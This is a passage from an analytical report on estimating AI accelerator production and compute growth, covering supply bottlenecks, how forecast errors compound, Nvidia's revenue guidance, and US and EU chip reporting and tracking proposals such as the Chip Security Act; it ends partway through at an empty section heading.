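accelerators = capacity × allocation × yield ÷ need per accelerator

- Capacity is the year's total for all suppliers.
- Allocation is the share that goes to the designer or product in the forecast.
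- Yield is the share that ends up in working accelerators. For a powered site, it is the share of the electricity that reaches the computing equipment.
- Need is how much of the input one accelerator uses.

The example below is for one designer with a single product. All the figures are invented, and only capacity varies.

| Input | Capacity (low / middle / high) | Allocation | Yield | Need | Accelerators, millions |
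|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 500,000 / 600,000 / 700,000 wafers | 60% | 95% | 1/16 wafer | 4.56 / 5.47 / 6.38 |
| HBM | 2.5 / 3.0 / 3.5 billion GB | 60% | 95% | 288 GB | 4.95 / 5.94 / 6.93 |
| Powered sites | 20 / 25 / 30 GW | 60% | 80% | 2 kW | 4.80 / 6.00 / 7.20 |
| Substrates | 11 / 12 / 13 million | 60% | 95% | 1 | 6.27 / 6.84 / 7.41 |
| Logic | 3.0 / 3.3 / 3.6 million wafers | 10% | 70% | 1/30 wafer | 6.30 / 6.93 / 7.56 |

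With every input at its middle value, packaging is the limiting factor and the estimate is 5.47 million accelerators. The estimate ranges from 4.56 million if every input is low to 6.38 million if every input is high.

The middle answer is too optimistic, however, because one low capacity is enough to reduce output, while a high one helps only if the others are large enough to match. If each capacity is equally likely to be low, middle or high, independently of the others, the average over all 243 combinations is 5.03 million, 8% below the middle answer. Packaging is the limit in half of the combinations, powered sites in 26% and HBM in 22%.

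Precise data on an input are useful only if that input might limit accelerator production. If the forecaster learned that logic capacity was exactly 3.3 million wafers, the possible range would still be 4.56–6.38 million accelerators. If the forecaster instead learned that packaging capacity was exactly 600,000 wafers, the range would narrow to 4.80–5.47 million.

The limiting input can also change from year to year. Packaging was a main limit in 2025, but by mid-2026 TSMC was also short of wafers and testers. A shortage of powered sites, unlike a shortage of parts, still lets designers sell accelerators that buyers cannot yet switch on. Companies can also use parts stored in an earlier year, so output can temporarily exceed the model's limit.

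### When errors cancel

Errors in the estimates of capacity, allocation, yield and need multiply together. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 1.44. If all four errors shift the forecast in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 2.07.

Separate estimates based on channel checks can be wrong in the same direction when analysts share sources. If two analysts each have a typical error of 20% and use different contacts, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 14%. If both rely on the same equipment maker, averaging does not reduce the error.

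Epoch AI draws each uncertain input independently in its model of packaging, memory and logic. That is reasonable for a wafer price and a packaging yield, but less so for TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 2025. A source that overcounts TSMC's machines in one year will probably overcount them in the next. Epoch's intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

Shared errors are harmless in some calculations. A forecaster who overestimates capacity by 15% in both years will still get the growth rate right.

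### From a wrong amount to a wrong date

Forecasters often want to know when the world will reach a certain amount of computing power. If the true amount today is smaller than the estimate, the world will reach the target later. The delay is:

delay = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

If an estimate of computing power is twice the true amount, the forecast date is one doubling time too early, because the true amount has to double once to reach the estimate. If the estimate is 1.8 times the true amount, the date is too early by about 85% of a doubling time, since the base-2 logarithm of 1.8 is about 0.85.

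Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the stock of all accelerators sold to date grew at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The table shows how far a 1.8-fold error moves a forecast date for different quantities.

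| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Delay from a 1.8-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of all accelerators sold | 2.6× | 8.7 months | 7.4 months |
| Capacity for agentic inference | 4.6× | 5.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Nvidia GPUs per year (Fubon, 2026–2028) | 1.23× | 40 months | 34 months |

Epoch's first estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was about 1.8 times Amazon's own figure. If those chips followed the world trend, an error of that size would make a forecast for Trainium2 about seven and a half months too early. But it changed the world total by less than 5%, which would shift a forecast of that total by less than three weeks.

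The same percentage error is much more serious for a quantity that grows slowly, because it equals more years of growth. A 1.8-fold error in Nvidia's annual GPU output equals almost three years of growth at the rate Fubon Research expects.

#### The choice of unit

"Agentic inference" in the table means running AI models that work through long tasks. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Li's analysis, Epoch measures a chip's capacity for this by estimating how many requests it can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. This depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a newer version of Blackwell, has eight times the capacity of an H200, although it performs only about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

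The choice of unit can therefore change a forecast as much as the missing data do. Epoch's newer measure is also less certain, because a test on the AI model Kimi K3 achieved only about half the throughput Epoch had calculated for the GB300. Epoch expects growth in this capacity to slow, partly because the gain from the GB300 to Rubin is about 2.2-fold, much smaller than the gain from Hopper to Blackwell.

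### Why an error in the growth rate is worse

An error in the estimate of current computing power shifts every forecast date by the same number of months, while an error in the growth rate shifts later dates by more. Before the 2.5-fold estimate, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A forecaster who knew the current amount exactly but used 3.3 when the true rate was 2.5 would forecast dates that were too early, and the error would grow the further ahead the forecast went.

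| Target | Date at 3.3× a year | Date at 2.5× a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's amount | 23 months | 30 months | 7 months |
| 100 times today's amount | 46 months | 60 months | 14 months |

After four years, the forecast amount would be three times the true one.

The newer estimate is outside the older interval mainly because the two cover different periods. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume after the release of ChatGPT. Any trend that starts in 2022 includes that surge. Growth was uneven in the quarterly table behind the 3.3-fold estimate, where the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter rose 4.6-fold in 2023, 2.4-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025. In an older Epoch estimate, the total computing power from Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

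The published interval reflects how closely the data fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters cannot use it to judge whether the next few years will resemble 2023 or 2024.

Epoch found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026. Later figures make this explanation more likely. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the following quarter, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third calendar quarter at 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as in the second.

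### How earlier forecasts fared

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* identified packaging and HBM as the main limits on accelerator production. It assumed that production would grow by 30–100% a year, broadly in line with plans to expand both. It concluded that a single developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. At a doubling time of 9 months, growth from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than three years.

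The study was right about what would be scarce in 2025. Packaging and memory have since grown at rates near the top of the range it assumed. Estimates of TSMC's year-end packaging capacity rose about 90% in 2025, and Micron's estimate of the HBM market rose 94% by value. The number of accelerators has probably grown more slowly than the number of wafers, because each package is now larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study, apparently the same one, for its view that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030. By that account, chip supply could support 100,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4 used, while current growth requires 10,000 times as much. The conclusion would therefore hold even if the supply estimate were ten times too high. At a doubling time of 9 months, that margin equals about two and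 a half years of growth. This forecast therefore does not require exact packaging data, although predicting how many accelerators one company will receive next year would.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. It forecast growth of 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million in December 2027, with production rising about 1.65-fold a year and chips improving about 1.35-fold. Packaging and memory supply would therefore have to grow enough to support about 65% more production each year.

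That path reaches roughly 18 million at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that companies had sold 20 million by then, of which 12–16 million were running. The forecast was therefore slightly low for accelerators sold but too high for accelerators in use. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will pass 100 million about three months earlier than forecast.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every 9 months, and projected that the largest single cluster in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and use 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI later found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. After two years at that pace, the largest data centre would have about 1.7 times the computing power implied by the older trend, putting it seven months ahead. The comparison is approximate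 because the older trend is for clusters rather than data centres.

In May 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the world's stock of computing power would grow about threefold during 2026, as it had in 2025, because hyperscalers planned to keep raising capital spending by about 70% a year. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the five largest spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. But the stock had grown 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Some of the newer spending will pay for accelerators that arrive later, but higher memory and equipment prices probably also mean that each dollar buys less than Epoch expected.

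### What Nvidia and analysts expect now

In August 2026, Nvidia's customers expected their demand to double in the following year, but Nvidia thought its suppliers could support revenue growth of only about 70% in fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. Jensen Huang said growth without supply constraints "would be a lot, a lot higher," Tom's Hardware reported. In November, Nvidia raised the figure to about 75%. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that finance chief Colette Kress repeated it on 1 December.

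The forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue rose by more than the five-percentage-point increase in growth suggests, because expected revenue for fiscal 2027 had also risen. If in August Nvidia was expecting fourth-quarter revenue of $120 billion, growth of 70% would have meant about $690 billion in fiscal 2028. The newer forecast implies about $741 billion, 7% more.

None of this gives the number of accelerators, because revenue also depends on prices, which Nvidia plans to change for fiscal 2028, and on CPU sales, which Kress expects to more than double. Tom's Hardware cites a Fubon forecast of 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028, 51% above Fubon's figure for 2026, or growth of 23% a year. If GPU numbers grow evenly, Nvidia's revenue per GPU would have to rise 42% in fiscal 2028 for its total revenue to grow 75%. If all of Fubon's growth came in 2027, revenue per GPU would still have to rise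 16%. Networking, CPUs and more expensive Rubin systems could account for much of this rise, but Fubon's forecast may also be too low. Even an accurate GPU count would understate the growth in computing power, because each new GPU is faster.

Hyperscalers' capital spending is another check on Nvidia's forecast. Hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products from Nvidia in the October quarter, equal to 26% of the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending in the third calendar quarter. If Nvidia's revenue reaches $741 billion with the same mix of customers, hyperscalers will account for about $386 billion. For Nvidia's share to stay at 26%, their capital spending would have to reach about $1.5 trillion. Understanding AI says only that analysts expect "well north of $1 trillion" in 2027, so the forecast is plausible, but Nvidia may need a larger share of hyperscalers' capital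 spending to meet it.

#### Bias in a seller's forecasts

Nvidia has reasons to make its forecasts too high, because high forecasts support its share price and encourage suppliers to build factories. Saying that supply limits its sales also encourages customers to order early and lets Nvidia attribute slower growth to production rather than demand.

A company also has reasons to make its forecasts too low. Investors punish companies more for missing forecasts than for beating them, and a missed forecast can lead to lawsuits. A company may also leave out supplies it hopes to obtain but has not secured.

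For the October 2026 quarter, the latest it has reported, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion, give or take 2%. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, 7% above the midpoint. The forecast excluded sales of data-centre accelerators to China, which came to $2.4 billion. Without them, revenue was still 5% above the midpoint. This is weak evidence about how accurate a full-year forecast would be, because Nvidia already has most of a quarter's orders and parts when it forecasts that quarter.

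Longer forecasts are harder to judge. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia's executives cited "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over the next 14 months. If Nvidia meets its latest quarterly forecast, its data-centre revenue over that period will be about $455 billion, 9% below the executives' figure. If the $500 billion also included sales from earlier in 2025, the comparable revenue would be about $590 billion, and the executives' figure would have been too low. Both revenue totals also include networking and older chips.

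Revenue is forecast to reach $130 billion in the January 2027 quarter, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the January quarter has an extra week, as Tom's Hardware notes, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

### Are revenue and power enough?

Most of the missing data arguably do not matter, because accelerators are so expensive and use so much electricity that a large error in the world total would be noticed. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI calculated that the accelerators in its first estimate, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, would draw over 10 gigawatts. A data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which brings the total to over 20 gigawatts. Selling twice as many of the same chips would have required another 20 gigawatts and a similar increase in spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also covers 86 sites with an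 estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, which gives a partial count that does not start from Nvidia's revenue.

This argument works for large errors but not for small ones. Epoch AI estimates that, in late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. The figure was 4.4 times for Trainium2 and 2.3 times for the GB300. Moving a tenth of a budget from GB300s to TPU v6es would therefore buy 15% more computing power. Power use varies less, but 100 megawatts can still support about twice as many H100-equivalents with the newest chips as with H100s.

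Even an exact world total would not show how much computing power each developer has. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, based on Epoch's range of 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's range, 1.25 million to 2.19 million, falls within Google DeepMind's, so it would still be unclear which of the two had more.

A company's share of computing power can also change when the total does not. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI gave it use of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that Anthropic had a little over 1 million at the end of 2025, so the contract increased its computing power by up to 30%. It did not change world chip sales or the site's potential power use.

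Errors in these shares can move a forecast by more than errors in the total. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their use each year while the world total triples, so their share doubles about every 2.4 years. If they started with 15% instead, the low end of Epoch's estimate, they would reach any given share a year later. An error of the same size in the world total would cause a delay of less than four months.

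The date matters because these companies can grow faster than the industry only until they use most of its computing power. Epoch calculates that keeping up fourfold growth after that would require global capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

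## What governments can learn, and proposals for more reporting

Governments can demand figures that companies keep from investors. So far they have mostly asked about exports, large AI models and energy use, and none of the main American or European rules produces a full count of accelerators. The United States came closer in late 2026. In November the Commerce Department began requiring monthly reports on some shipments to five countries. By early December, Congress was close to passing a bill that would let the department record the location and user of every exported accelerator.

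### What each policy needs to count

Policies that try to control AI development through its hardware, often called compute governance, depend on five counts.

| Count | Policy that needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | Decisions about exports to China | Officials cannot tell how much an import would add to Chinese supply |
| Chips sold | Quotas by product or country | Nobody outside the seller and its regulator can check the quota |
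| Chips moved | Export controls | A legal sale to one country can become an illegal one to another |
| Chips clustered | Reporting thresholds for large clusters | An owner can split a cluster on paper and stay below the threshold |
| Chips used | Limits on training, and on renting to certain customers | A fully documented fleet can still do forbidden work |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes H200 exports to China depend on sales in the United States. The bureau, known as BIS, runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

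Enforcing an international limit on training would require several of these counts at once. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed, would take about 290 days to reach the limit. If the owner could combine it with a second cluster of the same size that inspectors didn't know about, the run would reach the limit in about 145 days. Even inspectors who knew about every chip would need to know whether the clusters were training a model or answering customers' questions.

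### The powers governments have tried

The table covers the main American and European measures up to early December 2026.

| Measure | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supply-chain request, 2021 | Chipmakers and their customers, to the Commerce Department | Production, inventory, backlog, main customers | A summary and non-confidential answers | Happened once |
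| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | AI developers and owners of large clusters, to the Commerce Department | Location and computing power of clusters | Nothing by company | Order revoked, rule never finalised |
| AI diffusion rule, 2025 | Exporters and approved data-centre operators, to BIS | Shipments and chips received | Nothing by company | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and resellers, to BIS | Product, quantity, buyer and destination of some shipments | Nothing by company | In force |
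| Chip Security Act | Exporters and others in the supply chain, to the Commerce Department | Chips whose location they can't confirm, and perhaps every exported chip | Nothing by company | Awaiting a final vote |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office on request | Training computation, training time and energy | No hardware details | In force |
| EU Chips Act | Chip companies, to the European Commission | Production capacity and disruptions | No company data | In force, but compulsory only in a declared crisis |
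| EU data-centre reporting | Data-centre operators, to a European database | Power, floor area and energy use | Totals by country and for the EU | In force |

#### The 2021 request

In September 2021, during a chip shortage that had stopped production at car factories, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for data. It asked producers for their output, inventory and backlog, and for each product's three largest customers and their shares of sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could compel companies to respond. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea worried about their trade secrets, and TSMC said it had not handed over data on particular customers.

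The department received more than 150 responses. Its summary, published in January 2022, reported that the median chip buyer's inventory had dropped from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. No single company could have supplied that figure. However, the most important supplier declined to answer in full the question about main customers, which was the only one that bore directly on allocation.

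#### Cluster reports

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The reports had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed that companies file these reports quarterly and include their plans for the next six months. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds for clusters or models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalised the rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

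Export rules measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The next table uses this figure to compare government thresholds written in different units.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
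|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one cluster | 50,000 (8-bit) or 100,000 (16-bit) |
| AI diffusion rule, most countries | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| AI diffusion rule, small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | 1,700 |
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP for restricted customers | 750 |
| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | 340 |

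A fixed threshold covers more sites as chips improve. About 20,000 Blackwell accelerators, drawing roughly 42 megawatts, provide as much 8-bit computing power as 50,000 H100s. Few if any clusters were that large when Biden signed the order, but by 2026 a mid-sized data centre could qualify.

#### The AI diffusion rule

BIS published the diffusion rule in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could import without a special agreement. To apply the caps, BIS would have needed a running total of shipments to each country, which would have given it something close to a ledger of exports.

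Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and that it formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

#### Europe's three laws

The AI Act is the only one of the three European laws that directly concerns AI training. Developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation and time they used for training and give these records to the AI Office if it asks. They must also notify the European Commission when the computation used to train a model passes 10²⁵ operations.

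These figures allow a rough estimate of the number of chips. A developer that used 10²⁵ operations in 90 days needed about 3,250 H100s if they ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, or 5,200 if they ran at 25%. But the estimate covers one training run, not the developer's whole fleet, and doesn't show who owned the chips.

The EU Chips Act comes closest to covering packaging capacity. In normal times, the Commission and national governments monitor the supply chain using information that companies provide voluntarily. If the EU declares a supply crisis, the Commission can require companies to describe their production capacity. But most companies that make CoWoS packages, HBM and large substrates have their factories in Asia, so even a compulsory request might produce little information about accelerators.

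Under the energy rules, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report every year. The threshold is low enough to include almost any site with many accelerators. But the reports combine accelerators with ordinary servers, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, limits the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires more detailed regular reports on accelerators than any of the other measures.

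Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They do not need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report the shipment. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each monthly report must give:

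- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any further users
- the product name, stock number and TPP
- the quantity and date.

BIS can multiply the quantity by the TPP to find the computing power in a shipment, while outsiders have to guess a price or a mix of products. Licence applications should give it similar information about other buyers. Within a year or so, the bureau could have a good count of new legal shipments to all five countries. These reports won't cover accelerators that arrived earlier, or those in other countries or the United States.

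Malaysia may produce a second count. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the country's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The two figures are most useful together. If a company imported 100,000 Blackwells for a site, running them would take about 209 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the site drew only 100 megawatts, many of the chips would be switched off, barely used or somewhere else, and inspectors would have a reason to visit.

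#### Who is renting

The rule requires a licence to supply accelerators to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, or just over four Blackwell racks. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they comply, their applications will give BIS its first systematic list of large rentals to Chinese companies.

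Exporters must obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. Most of the information about customers does not go to BIS automatically, so the bureau may see many of the records only when it investigates. If a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

BIS may also lack the authority to enforce part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its authority to such services. A court could read that support as an admission that the existing law is not enough. The House has passed the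 bill, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

#### Foundries and packagers

A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), made chip factories and outside packagers responsible for checking that their customers are not ordering restricted accelerators under another description. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports on chip designers with only provisional "authorized" status. The November rule narrows the ways designers in some countries can avoid these controls.

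These are the only regular US reports that start with manufacturing, but they are meant to catch front companies such as those that ordered dies for Huawei. Large American designers such as Nvidia already have approved status, so the reports do not show how many chips TSMC makes or packages in total.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require data-centre accelerators to have a "chip security mechanism" when a company exports them or moves them within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted the chip to a country such as China.

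The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but the final text was not yet public.

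U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the version that Huizenga offered in June. It accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site
- periodic statements by an American or other trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks, in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other method that the commerce secretary finds reliable.

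The secretary chooses among these and can set different requirements for different regions and companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports the bill, described it as tagging every chip that leaves the country. Her description goes further than the June text, under which a cloud company's statement could be enough.

#### What the Commerce Department would learn

The June text allows but does not require the secretary to keep a record of where each exported accelerator is and who currently uses it. The secretary could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Such a record would be the first official count of accelerators outside the United States.

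The bill's reporting requirements also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Under the June version, the final rule "may include" this duty.

The other limits are firmer. The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, and the secretary cannot use them to demand physical changes to hardware or a remote off switch. They cover a chip manufacturer only if it also designs the chips, so TSMC would not have to add mechanisms to the accelerators it makes for Nvidia. The secretary can also waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they unduly burden American competitiveness and two other conditions hold.

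Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, criticises the March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman objects that the department would have a year from enactment to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original bill, and that improved ones might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

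Surprise matters more than the size of an audit. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 accelerators but 500 are missing. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance is about 45%, and the inspector would need to check nearly 300 chips to raise it to 95%. But an owner with a few weeks' notice could borrow hardware to fill the gaps, and these odds would then be of little use. Inspectors would also need to check something harder to copy than a serial number, because smugglers have faked serial numbers before.

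### How the main proposals would work

#### A registry

A full registry would follow each accelerator from the factory to its last owner.

1. The packager or designer gives the accelerator a unique number after its final test and enters it in the registry.
2. The seller and the buyer both report each sale.
3. The data-centre operator reports where and when it installs the chip.
4. The owner reports any later move, resale or repair.
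5. The owner proves that it has destroyed the chip before removing it from the registry.

Errors and false entries are easier to find when two parties report each step. If a packager reports 500,000 finished accelerators in a quarter, and the designer reports selling 440,000 and adding 50,000 to its stock, 10,000 are unaccounted for and need to be explained. They may have failed a later test or gone to engineers as samples.

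A registry would replace most estimates of how many accelerators have been sold and who owns them. It would not show how much CoWoS capacity TSMC has, how much HBM Nvidia has ordered or whether an installed chip is being used. It would also leave out chips sold before it opened, but if growth continued at 2.6-fold a year, those chips would make up only 15% of the total two years later.

#### Location checks

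The most technical option in the Chip Security Act relies on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nothing travels faster than 300. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply 4 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away, and is probably within 400. The nearest Chinese city is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

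An owner who slows the reply only makes the chip look further away. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key, so that a device near the landmark could answer for a chip that is somewhere else. The check needs landmarks fairly close to the data centres, because a long delay is weak evidence of where the chip is.

Chips that do not reply are the harder problem. A chip may be silent because it is broken, in storage, disconnected for security or in a smuggler's data centre. If 1% of 3 million exported chips were silent in a given month for innocent reasons and another 3,000 were silent because they had been smuggled, about 91% of the silent chips would be false alarms. BIS would have to decide which to pursue, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the whole law to add only ten people to the bureau.

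#### Customer checks

Several proposals would require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. The companies would also identify each customer's ultimate owner, track how much computing power the customer rents, and report customers above a threshold. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The department had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

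Customer checks would help show who uses the computing power, which a registry of owners cannot do. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. A registry could show that accelerators were in a Thai data centre, but not that someone in Beijing was training a model on them.

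Developers can easily get around checks that each company runs separately. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in total, with no site above the November rule's threshold. This would work poorly for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but well for running models. To notice it, a government would have to collect the reports in one place and check which customers have the same owner.

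#### Capacity reports

None of the previous proposals would supply the figures on packaging, memory and substrates that forecasters lack. Companies could report these to a statistical agency, which would publish totals after a delay. For packaging, a useful report would give average capacity for the quarter, wafers started and good packages finished, broken down by package size. Every company would use the same definitions, so that readers don't confuse year-end rates with yearly production, or TSMC's own work with stages done by outside packagers.

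Publishing totals after a six-month delay would make them only slightly less useful to policymakers. If growth is known to be between twofold and threefold a year, an analyst can estimate the current amount from a six-month-old total to within about 10%. The delay would make the figures much less useful to a competitor, because packaging figures predict shipments only about two months ahead, and after six months the accelerators would already be in customers' data centres.

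The next table shows which of the seven undisclosed quantities each proposal would supply, and adds a repeat of the 2021 survey for comparison.

| Quantity | Registry | Location checks | Customer checks | Capacity reports | Repeat of 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Output | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allocation | No | No | No | Only if divided by customer | Main customers |
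| Commitments | No | No | No | No | Order backlog |
| Inventory | Finished chips | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fleet | Yes | Exported chips that reply | No | No | No |
| Chips in use | Whether installed | Whether switched on | Who rents them | No | No |

Purchase commitments are the least covered. Even the survey's data on order backlogs would not separate firm orders from cancellable ones or show what Nvidia has agreed to pay for memory in 2028, so a government would have to ask for the contracts to find out.

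### Objections and replies

#### Feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

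Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. Eastland reports that the company will require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This requirement undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it does not show that the software would report correct locations if an owner tried to falsify them.

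The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that companies would spend less than $214 million a year answering requests for information, which would keep them below the legal threshold for an expensive private-sector mandate. The estimate for companies excludes the security mechanisms, because exporters already need a licence for advanced AI chips and the law on mandates does not count new licence conditions. It therefore doesn't show whether audits or location checks would be cheap.

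Supporters answer that the benefits of verification could offset its burdens. An earlier draft of the U.S. House of Representatives text, from 2025, argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. This is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, which now face licence requirements because of diversion, but it depends on the government relaxing those requirements. The bill asks the secretary to consider doing so but does not require it.

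#### Trade secrets and collusion

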